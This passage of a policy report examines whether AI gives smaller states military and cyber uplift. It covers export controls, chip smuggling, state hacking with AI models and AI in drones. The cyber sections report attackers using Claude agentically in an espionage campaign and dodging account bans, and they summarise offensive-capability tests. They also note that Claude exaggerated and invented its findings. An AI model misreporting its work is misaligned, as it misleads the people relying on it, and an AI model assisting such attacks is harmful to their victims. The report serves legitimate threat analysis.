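The rules for chips are older and much more detailed. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended licensing to most of the world. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* divided countries into three tiers.

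The top tier, the United States and 18 close allies, could buy chips almost freely, while the bottom tier, which included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. Each of the more than 100 countries in between could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more available under special arrangements. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips per buyer per year did not count towards this limit. Despite being NATO members, Estonia and Turkey were in the middle tier, along with Ghana, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

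The rule also restricted exports of model weights, if the model was closed and had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. At the speed SK Telecom planned for its H200 chips, training such a model takes

10²⁶ ÷ (3.84 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 3 million chip-days

That is 30,000 chips for 100 days, which a middle-tier country could have managed only by putting most of its allowance into one cluster. The ceilings could therefore have kept a country from training frontier models. They would have done almost nothing to keep it from running one, because a single order of 1,700 chips would not have counted toward the allowance and would have been enough for 26 installations of Kimi K3 at the 64 chips each that Moonshot recommends.

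The weight controls exempted open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. They also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, even those above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Both exemptions are sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But with these exemptions, each improvement in open models, including Chinese ones, would have reduced the number of American models under control.

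The rule never properly took effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Its AI Action Plan, released that July, took almost the opposite approach. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes it as a plan to export American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. In January 2026 the administration also relaxed its licensing policy on some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

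The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which of the older rules still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to clarify that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group*. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, treats the clarification as an admission of failed enforcement and argues that American firms may have been selling chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for over a year.

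### The rule of November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The fullest account so far is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a subsidiary in Dubai gains nothing by its address. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs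 about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A data centre in Abu Dhabi can therefore provide such companies with about 760 H100s' worth of computing before its suppliers need a licence. This is half the size of the cluster SK Telecom used to train A.X K1, and enough to run 11 installations of Kimi K3.

Linked data centres count as one, but a customer that rented from several unconnected owners might stay under the limit at each. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS can't easily control chips it has already allowed to be exported, so this threat works only on owners who expect to buy more, which most do because chips improve quickly.

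The second part of the rule restored licence requirements for chip exports to several groups of countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might divert chips elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

This exception could matter as much as the restriction. Suppose a Malaysian ministry and an American cloud company both want to build a data centre in Johor. The ministry's supplier has to apply for a licence and may wait months or be refused, while the American company's supplier only has to file a report. The ministry may well rent from the American company instead, and a rule meant to prevent leaks to China would then have made Malaysia more dependent on the United States.

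The same rule formally abolished most of what remained of the January 2025 plan, including the controls on model weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details such as the 12-million limit may change.

### Which rules are aimed at smaller states

Few of these measures were designed to stop a smaller state from attacking anyone.

| American measure | Main concern behind it | Effect on smaller states |
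|---|---|---|
| Chip controls since October 2022 | China | Chinese-owned companies on their territory need licences |
| Three-tier plan, January 2025 | Chips and models reaching China and other "countries of concern" | Import ceilings for more than 100 countries, dropped before they mattered |
| Letter of 12 June 2026 | Misuse of Fable's cyber skills, with China and Russia in the legal grounds | Loss of two models for 19 days or longer |
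| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Companies from China and other embargoed countries | Limits on whom their data centres can serve |
| Licences for five more countries, November 2026 | Diversion of chips | Local buyers need licences and American ones do not |
| Embargoes on Iran and North Korea | The conduct of those two governments | Almost no legal supply of chips or hosted models |

Only the last row closely matches the danger in claim 3, that AI gives smaller states real uplift. Iran and North Korea are also among the arms-embargoed countries in the remote-access rule, so their companies face the same 760-chip limit in foreign data centres. In the other cases, the US government was mostly worried about China, and smaller states mattered as routes to it.

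Claim 4, that producers' decisions shape the danger, may therefore be true largely by accident. American decisions clearly change what Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates can get. But officials set the limits with Chinese training runs in mind, so they have had no reason to ask how few chips a smaller state would need for an attack. A policy designed to prevent such attacks would apply to much smaller quantities, and to particular customers instead of whole countries.

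### How much gets through

Smuggling to China gives a rough idea of how well export controls work against a determined buyer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, with the rest bought legally or made domestically.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reached this figure by estimating the number of smuggled chips both when they were diverted from legal supply chains and when they were sold. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, and got about 700,000.

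The two estimates are close, but both depend on guesses. For the supply-side estimate, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Other researchers have published estimates of the same order of magnitude, but these are not fully independent, because Epoch AI modelled part of its own estimate on one of them.

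A few large operations seem to account for most of the diverted chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Still, reports like these probably help explain why Singapore and Malaysia are on the November list.

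Smuggling also grew as the controls tightened. Epoch AI estimates that about 160,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when Washington temporarily blocked even the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The controls still hurt China a lot, because smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price and the supply is unreliable.

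A few dozen chips seem very easy to buy on the grey market. One Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, which is three or four times what Kimi K3 needs. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China. An Iranian or North Korean agent could perhaps buy them there too, although Epoch AI counted only chips that went to China. Estonia or Ghana would have no reason to use the grey market, because they can buy or rent chips openly.

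### China's own controls

China has also used its place in the supply chain, mostly against the United States, as when it banned gallium exports in 2024. It has restricted its own companies too. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it, and Epoch AI found that legal sales did not resume. Beijing did this during a chip shortage, presumably to make Chinese companies buy from Huawei and to leave Washington with less to withhold.

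For smaller states, China's most important decision is whether its companies may keep publishing model weights. It could legally stop them by adding weights to its list of restricted exports, as it did in 2020 with several AI technologies, including speech recognition and software that recommends content to users. Those additions gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. China had evidently not stopped open releases by 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's move towards a more closed approach could be for commercial reasons, since it earns little from downloads.

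China could also lose foreign sales by closing this route. Chatham House notes that most countries depend on some part of the American supply of AI, while others prefer China's open alternatives. RANE warned in June 2026 that American limits on frontier models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Likewise, American companies could gain sales if China stopped publishing its models and the United States did not. A smaller state would lose both sources only if the two governments restricted access at the same time. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who argue that American export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, would presumably expect even joint restrictions to fail eventually.

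## Cyberattacks by smaller states: what AI adds

North Korea and Iran were carrying out serious cyberattacks long before chatbots existed, and dozens of other governments bought tools to break into phones. Claim 3, that AI gives smaller states real uplift, therefore depends on how much AI adds to capabilities that were already fairly strong.

### What smaller states could do without AI

North Korea uses cyberattacks mostly to steal money. In February 2016 its hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders for nearly $1 billion over SWIFT. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million got through. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI.

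Iran has more often tried to disrupt or destroy computer systems. American officials blamed it for an attack in 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Ten years later Iranian hackers knocked out many of the Albanian government's online services, and Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. Some operations needed very little skill. In late 2023, at American water plants, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards got into controllers that still had the manufacturer's default password.

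A smaller state can also use a great power's tools. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. It relied on attack code developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked a month earlier. The US government couldn't take the code back, just as a developer can't take back published weights. But Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and computers that had it were safe.

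Governments without skilled hackers can buy spyware. The best-known product, Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, can read messages and switch on the microphone of a target's phone. Between 2011 and 2023, at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices, according to Feldstein and Kot at the Carnegie Endowment. Ghana's telecoms regulator agreed in 2015 to pay $8 million for Pegasus through a local reseller. The United Arab Emirates also hired former American intelligence staff to hack for it.

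A government with money but no hackers could already buy spyware such as Pegasus to spy on a dissident or a rival's foreign minister, and AI adds little to that. Pegasus is much less useful for stealing from a bank or shutting down a ministry's computers. Those attacks required a trained team, which North Korea and Iran spent years building. AI could make the most difference by helping states without such a team carry them out.

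### What AI companies have caught state hackers doing

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published one of the first reports on state-backed hackers' use of AI. They had closed accounts tied to five groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly looked things up, translated documents and fixed code, and OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered.

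The list of states has hardly changed since. Google (2025) again named North Korea, Iran and China, this time for trying to use AI at most stages of an attack, from studying the target to stealing its data. In early 2026, Google still saw no "paradigm shift" in what state-linked groups could do, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Some asked for the names and roles of staff in a company's finance or personnel department, which helps in writing a convincing fake email. A competent hacker could find this information without AI, but more slowly.

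The best evidence that AI makes a smaller state better at cyberattacks comes from the same report. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that this gave APT45 a stronger stock of attacks, which would be impractical to manage without AI. Threat reports rarely compare what attackers can do with and without AI, but this comparison is Google's judgement rather than a measurement, and the report doesn't link the prompts to any victim.

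Iran's recorded use of AI is less impressive. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a September report from Google, which found that Iranian operators had used AI to create fake personas and draft propaganda. Google thought this made them more productive but didn't greatly improve their results.

| Where the users came from | What they used AI for | What Google or Anthropic reported about the results |
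|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Studying known flaws and checking attack code | A stronger stock of attacks, no victims named |
| Iran | False personas, propaganda | Faster work, no major leap in influence |
| Saudi Arabia | Political satire and propaganda | Google did not find the material in circulation |
| Russia | Disguising malware aimed at Ukraine, monitoring Telegram channels | Malware in real use, with AI-written filler code |
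| China | Finding flaws, automated espionage | Break-ins at several organisations |

Only the first three are smaller states, and Google does not say that the Saudi users worked for their government. No comparable reports have come out about Ghana, Estonia or the dozens of governments that bought spyware.

The companies usually disable the accounts and use what they learned to improve their safeguards. This makes misuse more expensive but doesn't end it. Google has seen attackers register new accounts automatically and get paid access through middlemen. Mitchell reports that average black-market prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 and that demand rose sharply. The bans may have added to the price by making working accounts scarcer. North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars, can presumably afford the higher prices.

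### Whether less skilled attackers gain as much

The largest published set of cases comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions into a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to develop tools such as malware before an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is harder because the attacker has to react to what they find there.

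Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and the actual or possible harm. The share with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The most interesting finding for smaller states is that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the differences in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08). If risk depended mainly on expertise, the correlation should be much higher. Guru and colleagues infer that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

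That would be bad news if it held for governments too, but the study can't establish it. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it leaves out beginners who gave up and experts who avoided detection. The score measures how dangerous an account looked; it doesn't compare the same attacker with and without Claude. The published data doesn't identify which accounts, if any, belonged to smaller states.

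### Attacks that AI carries out largely by itself

An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools and deciding what to do next. The first well-documented espionage campaign by such an agent took place in 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers gave Anthropic's model Claude an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

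People still chose the targets and made the main decisions, including the final removal of data. They also had to check Claude's work, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary ones that anyone could download. The campaign stood out because of the software the group built around the model to connect these tools and keep the attack going. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, though dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques.

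GTG-1002 was the work of a producer state, so it showed at most that the method worked and that a commercial model was good enough for it. In late 2025, a state would still have needed engineers who could build the surrounding software.

That requirement has since become much weaker. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that several groups now use free frameworks that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these since at least August against organisations in sectors including government, finance, defence and energy. The frameworks can find and exploit simple weaknesses and adjust when something fails. A state that could not have built GTG-1002's software may now be able to download something similar.

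Google's November report also describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system watched for security patches to widely used software, worked out which flaw each one fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed the patch. The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. The analysts found comments in Russian but named no group or state, so a criminal gang could be responsible.

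Earlier in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, as TechInformed noted. The attack made that assessment look outdated, but it may still be right about reliability, since one working system is little evidence of how often such systems fail. Google found that the new frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave obvious traces, so they suit a gang attacking thousands of websites better than a spy who needs to stay hidden for a year.

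### What the companies cannot see

Google and Anthropic see misuse of their own hosted models, but not of open-weight models that hackers run on their own computers. A careful state has good reason to use open-weight models this way, so the published record probably overrepresents careless users, possibly by a lot. The automated attack in Google's November report used locally hosted models as well as frontier ones, and analysts learned about it because the hackers had left a server exposed. In May, Google reported a criminal group's attack code for a previously unknown flaw and concluded with high confidence that AI had helped write it, though probably not Google's own model. Google based this on textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score in the code, and the AI use would have been harder to detect if the hackers had deleted the comments.

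The companies also choose what to publish. Each has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, and those that sell security services benefit when customers worry about attacks. This doesn't make the cases false, but a growing number of reports is not a reliable measure of how much state hacking has grown.

Investigations of hacked networks provide a partial check, because investigators can find an intruder whatever model was involved. Google's reports draw on such investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant. If open models had already turned many inexperienced governments into capable attackers, investigators should be finding break-ins by states that had never carried one out before. The November findings instead involve criminals, suspected Chinese groups and the unidentified Russian speakers. This is only mild evidence against a big change so far, because an investigation can take months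 and often fails to identify the attacker.

### Tests on simulated networks

Tests avoid some of these problems, because the tester chooses the model and knows what it did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave an early account of such tests in March 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress through a simulated attack on a company's network. By the time of the account, the best one could complete more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. It managed nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, but no model finished the attack. The models did badly when they had to take apart unfamiliar software or manage several processes at once, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

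Within two months, a model had finished such an attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in AISI's tests on a simulated network called The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a test network of about 20 computers in four sections. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for this work. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

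K3 looked weaker in a second test, where models had to write working attack code for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code an attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The security firm Irregular ran separate tests and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models but had no confirmed successes on the hardest problems.

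These comparisons exaggerate K3's disadvantage for a smaller state. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, and the models often refuse to help them with attacks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so anyone who downloads it gets roughly the performance that the testers saw.

The results also go out of date quickly. By September, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was strong at building attack code, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, so the best open models may not have K3's weakness there now. The test limits also probably lower all the scores. Each attempt on The Last Ones stops at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that models would do better with more, which a government can pay for.

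Official forecasts have become more urgent over the same period. In 2025 the NCSC thought it "highly likely" (a probability of 80–90% in British intelligence) that AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into computer systems. On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk could now become outdated within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connects the warning to fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could soon catch up with American AI. All four already had experienced hackers, so the fear is more about stronger attacks from known opponents than attacks from new ones.

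### What the tests mean for a state with few specialists

Money would not be the main problem for a government with a dozen good engineers, no trained hackers and 64 rented chips running K3. AISI estimates that an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3 costs more per token, but even at Moonshot's full price of $3 per million input tokens, an attempt would cost around $300. If one in ten attempts succeeded, each success would cost about $3,000 on average. By comparison, Ghana agreed to pay $8 million for Pegasus.

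The success rate is much less certain than the price. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it contained a deliberate path to the goal, the attacker started with a foothold inside, and nobody was defending it. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

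Defenders matter because a state that fails against a real network may not get another try. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and lock the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, and the attempts are independent, its overall chance of success is

P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

The table uses K3's rate of one in ten and the seven in ten of the strongest closed model.

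| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Overall success at 1 in 10 | Overall success at 7 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 90% | 11% | 72% |

On an unmonitored network, the weaker model is just slower than the stronger one. If defenders notice half of each model's failures, the weaker model's attack usually fails, while the stronger model's still usually succeeds. Real success rates would be lower for both, but this suggests that a lag of a few months between open and closed models matters a lot when the target network is monitored and hardly at all when it isn't.

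Unreliable AI also suits North Korea's kind of theft better than planned sabotage, because a thief doesn't need one particular victim. A thief who tries 1,000 companies and gets into 2% of them has 20 victims, and the 980 failures do the thief little harm. A government that wants to get into a specific power company's network has only one target, and it may have to succeed before a war starts.

These tests don't cover some of the work, including getting the first foothold, deciding which results to believe, and hiding who is responsible. After the Bybit theft, North Korea still had to launder the money, using networks it had built over years. AI is better at other parts of the job. A small intelligence service that steals 50,000 documents in a foreign language no longer needs many translators to find the useful ones.

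AI is plausibly already helping North Korea and Iran, mainly by letting the same number of hackers make more attempts. There is much less evidence that it helps states with few specialists. Such a state could probably use AI to break into some neglected networks that were previously beyond it, but there is no public case of this. The headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, makes a stronger claim, but the examples in Google's September report involve criminals and states that were already hacking. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all of them have probably benefited. That may well be true, but it would not mean that newcomers have caught up with established attackers.

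Such a state could also buy AI attack tools instead of running a model itself. A company could combine an open model with one of the free frameworks, add technical support and sell the result to governments, much as NSO sells Pegasus. The buyer would then need operators more than hackers. The spyware trade gives some idea of how well suppliers' governments could control these sales. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, and Israel, which requires export licences for spyware, reportedly cut the number of countries allowed to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. These measures hurt NSO, but companies in other countries went on selling spyware. A seller of AI attack tools could be based anywhere, and if it used a downloaded model, no American or Chinese developer could switch its product off.

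### How much depends on basic neglect

The strongest reason to doubt that AI adds much is that attackers rarely need sophisticated methods. Google's analysts wrote in November that AI-driven break-ins still depend on stolen passwords and unpatched software, much as Woodward and Rogoyski had observed of earlier break-ins. The Iranians who got into American water plants in 2023 only had to try a default password.

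This is a good objection to the idea that AI gives smaller states a new kind of weapon, but a weaker one to uplift, which includes hitting more targets. Neglected systems have always far outnumbered the hackers with time to attack them, and many owners escaped attack for that reason. AI agents that work all night for a few hundred dollars reduce that protection. In a campaign that Google described in September, attackers used an AI agent to go from a single hacked cloud account to the mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

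AI also shortens the time an organisation can safely wait before installing a security fix. WannaCry's victims had two months to install Microsoft's fix. The automated system that Google found in November started work as soon as a fix came out, so an organisation that updates its software monthly could be vulnerable for weeks. Such attacks are still unreliable. After the makers of the web language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days. Most didn't work, but defenders still had to deal with them while looking for the ones that did.

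Good maintenance doesn't directly protect against flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google counted 22 such flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month isn't enough to establish a trend, and the count doesn't measure how many of the attackers used AI. Other precautions can still limit the damage. For example, attackers needed a valid password to exploit the flaw targeted by the criminal group's code from May.

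*Frontier AI* (2026), published by New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC New Zealand, four days before the Five Eyes warning, therefore tells organisations that effective security controls remain their best defence, even as AI finds more flaws. Estonia can follow that advice more easily than Albania could in 2022, or than a poor country whose ministries run old software without full-time security staff. Such poor countries may never use AI to attack anyone, but North Korea's hackers now have the capacity to try attacking all of them.

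## Weapons: what AI adds and who supplies it

An AI-run cyberattack needs a large and capable model, but most of the AI in today's weapons runs on a computer the size of a bank card. A government can therefore build or buy AI-guided drones without a frontier model. Any control producer states have over these weapons must come mainly from other things they supply, such as satellite links, motors and cloud services.

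### The parts of an AI-assisted drone

A drone attack involves finding the way, recognising a target, steering through the last seconds and, usually, staying in touch with an operator.

Most drones navigate by satellite signals such as GPS, which are weak and easy to jam. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur guided artillery shells from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A drone that loses the signal can estimate its position from its own speed and turns, but the errors add up. Software can correct them by matching the roads and rivers seen by a downward-facing camera with stored pictures of the route.

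To recognise a type of target, a drone needs a neural network trained on pictures in which people have marked the tanks, trucks and guns. Training needs chips and a lot of combat footage, but the finished network is small and easy to copy onto every drone. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can identify up to 64 types of military target.

Ukrainian engineers add a camera and a small computer to an ordinary drone so that the pilot can hand over control for the final few hundred metres, where jamming or a hill often breaks the radio link. The cheapest versions work without a trained neural network and follow a patch of the picture that contrasts with its surroundings. Better versions use a trained network, which is less likely to lose a tank that drives behind a tree.

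The link, which is not itself AI, can be a radio, a satellite terminal or a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, but it makes the drone heavier and slower, and Russian versions usually reach only 10 to 25 kilometres.

A hosted frontier model would be too slow to steer a drone. A drone flying at 160 km/h covers 44 metres a second, so it would travel nearly 90 metres during a two-second wait for an answer from California. It couldn't carry a frontier model either. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, while a Raspberry Pi 4, a popular hobbyist computer, has at most 8 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights would take 175 of these boards. Yet Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia's autonomous guidance systems run on this board or a Chinese equivalent, which costs about $100.

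| Task | Typical equipment | Needs a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Camera, motion sensors, stored maps, cheap computer | No |
| Target recognition | Small trained network, cheap computer | No |
| Guidance in the last seconds | Camera, cheap computer | No |
| Link to the operator | Radio, cable or satellite terminal | No, but a satellite link usually means a foreign supplier |
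| Ranking targets along a whole front | Data centre, many sensors, sometimes a large language model | Not necessarily, but one may help |

How much the last-second guidance adds depends mostly on jamming. Let a be the chance that the link survives the approach, b the chance that it then survives the last few hundred metres, and h the chance that a pilot with a working link hits the target. A pilot alone succeeds with probability

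P = a × b × h

If a computer takes over at the end and aims as well as the pilot, b drops out:

P = a × h

So guidance multiplies the hit rate by 1/b. With invented values of 60%, 40% and 80%, the rate rises from 19% to 48%, and an army needs about two drones per hit instead of five. Without jamming, b is 1 and guidance doesn't change the hit rate. A fibre-optic cable also overcomes jamming, without AI, but only as far as the cable reaches. Kostiuk and colleagues found that even modest navigation and aiming algorithms raised hit rates in 2024 against both moving vehicles and entrenched positions.

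### Ukraine's programme

Ukraine made very few drones of its own when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Its companies produced over 2 million small attack drones in 2024, and *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) cites a reported 4 million drones of all kinds for 2025. For 2026 the government set aside around €30 billion for 9 million drones, according to an earlier issue of Kryzhanivska's newsletter, or about €3,300 each. Ukraine's ground robots completed over 30,000 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*), though both figures include deliveries and evacuations.

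Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes that drone units make up a fifth of the force and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Those figures measure the role of drones, not of AI. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI in the war in Ukraine mostly speeds up people's work, while human operators still decide whether to kill. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, trained on more than 82,000 combat missions, can coordinate several drones, but units typically fly only three to eight at once. Frontline soldiers doubt that much larger swarms would work, because communications can be jammed or overloaded and more drones cost more.

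AI also helps headquarters sort through drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted radio calls, as in the Ukrainian system that flags 12,000 targets a week. Kostiuk and colleagues say such tools can shorten decisions from days to minutes. In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) note that armed forces increasingly use frontier language models to rank targets and support decisions. For conventional weapons, access to a frontier model could matter most in this use. Adoption-capacity theory predicts that it will also be the hardest use for a weak army to adopt, because it changes how the whole force works.

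Ukraine has itself become a supplier of military AI. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered Ukrainian companies and allied countries millions of drone videos and other battlefield data for training models. Partners may train models on the videos but may not take them away. A centre inside the defence ministry manages the data and can change or withdraw permission to use it.

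Neither the United States nor China can easily get such footage elsewhere. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy captures only a tiny part. American and Israeli combat footage comes largely from campaigns against weaker opponents and rarely shows two large armies fighting under constant jamming.

Ukraine's control over its partners probably resembles a developer's control over published weights. Once a partner has trained a model, Ukraine can withhold the next update but presumably can't take the model back. Steckler and Winter-Levy think this still gives Ukraine leverage, because tactics change quickly and an old model becomes less effective. That leverage would shrink after a peace deal, when the supply of new footage would stop. An ally that builds a drone with such a model doesn't need OpenAI or Alibaba.

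Russia seems to be moving faster towards weapons that need no operator. On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with drones that steer themselves, and Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without human help. A Ukrainian analyst quoted in the same issue thinks Russia is attacking in daylight partly to calibrate the cameras. This is a guess about motives, but it is plausible, because drones are easier to shoot down by day and Russia must be getting something in return.

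### Iran's drones in the 2026 war

Iran's war with the United States and Israel is much better evidence of what cheap, mass-produced weapons can do than of what AI adds. Iran fired an estimated 4,000 Shahed-136 and Arash-2 drones, or about 100 a day, between the start of the bombing on 28 February and the ceasefire on 8 April, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Defences shot down most of them, but the attacks damaged radars and reduced gas exports. Together with missiles and threats to shipping, they brought traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost to a standstill.

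RFE/RL gives a price of as little as $7,000 per drone, or $28 million for all 4,000. Other common estimates for a Shahed are $20,000 to $50,000, or $80 million to $200 million in total. The United States was firing missiles at them that cost $1 million or more each, so even at the highest estimate, one missile cost at least as much as 20 drones.

A basic Shahed doesn't need AI. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there using satellite navigation and motion sensors. This is good enough for fixed targets such as refineries and radar stations. AI would help more against moving targets such as ships and trucks, or under heavy jamming. Some of Iran's drones may have had AI, but their low price and large numbers are enough to explain what the campaign achieved. Showing that AI contributed would require hit rates for drones with and without it against similar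 defences.

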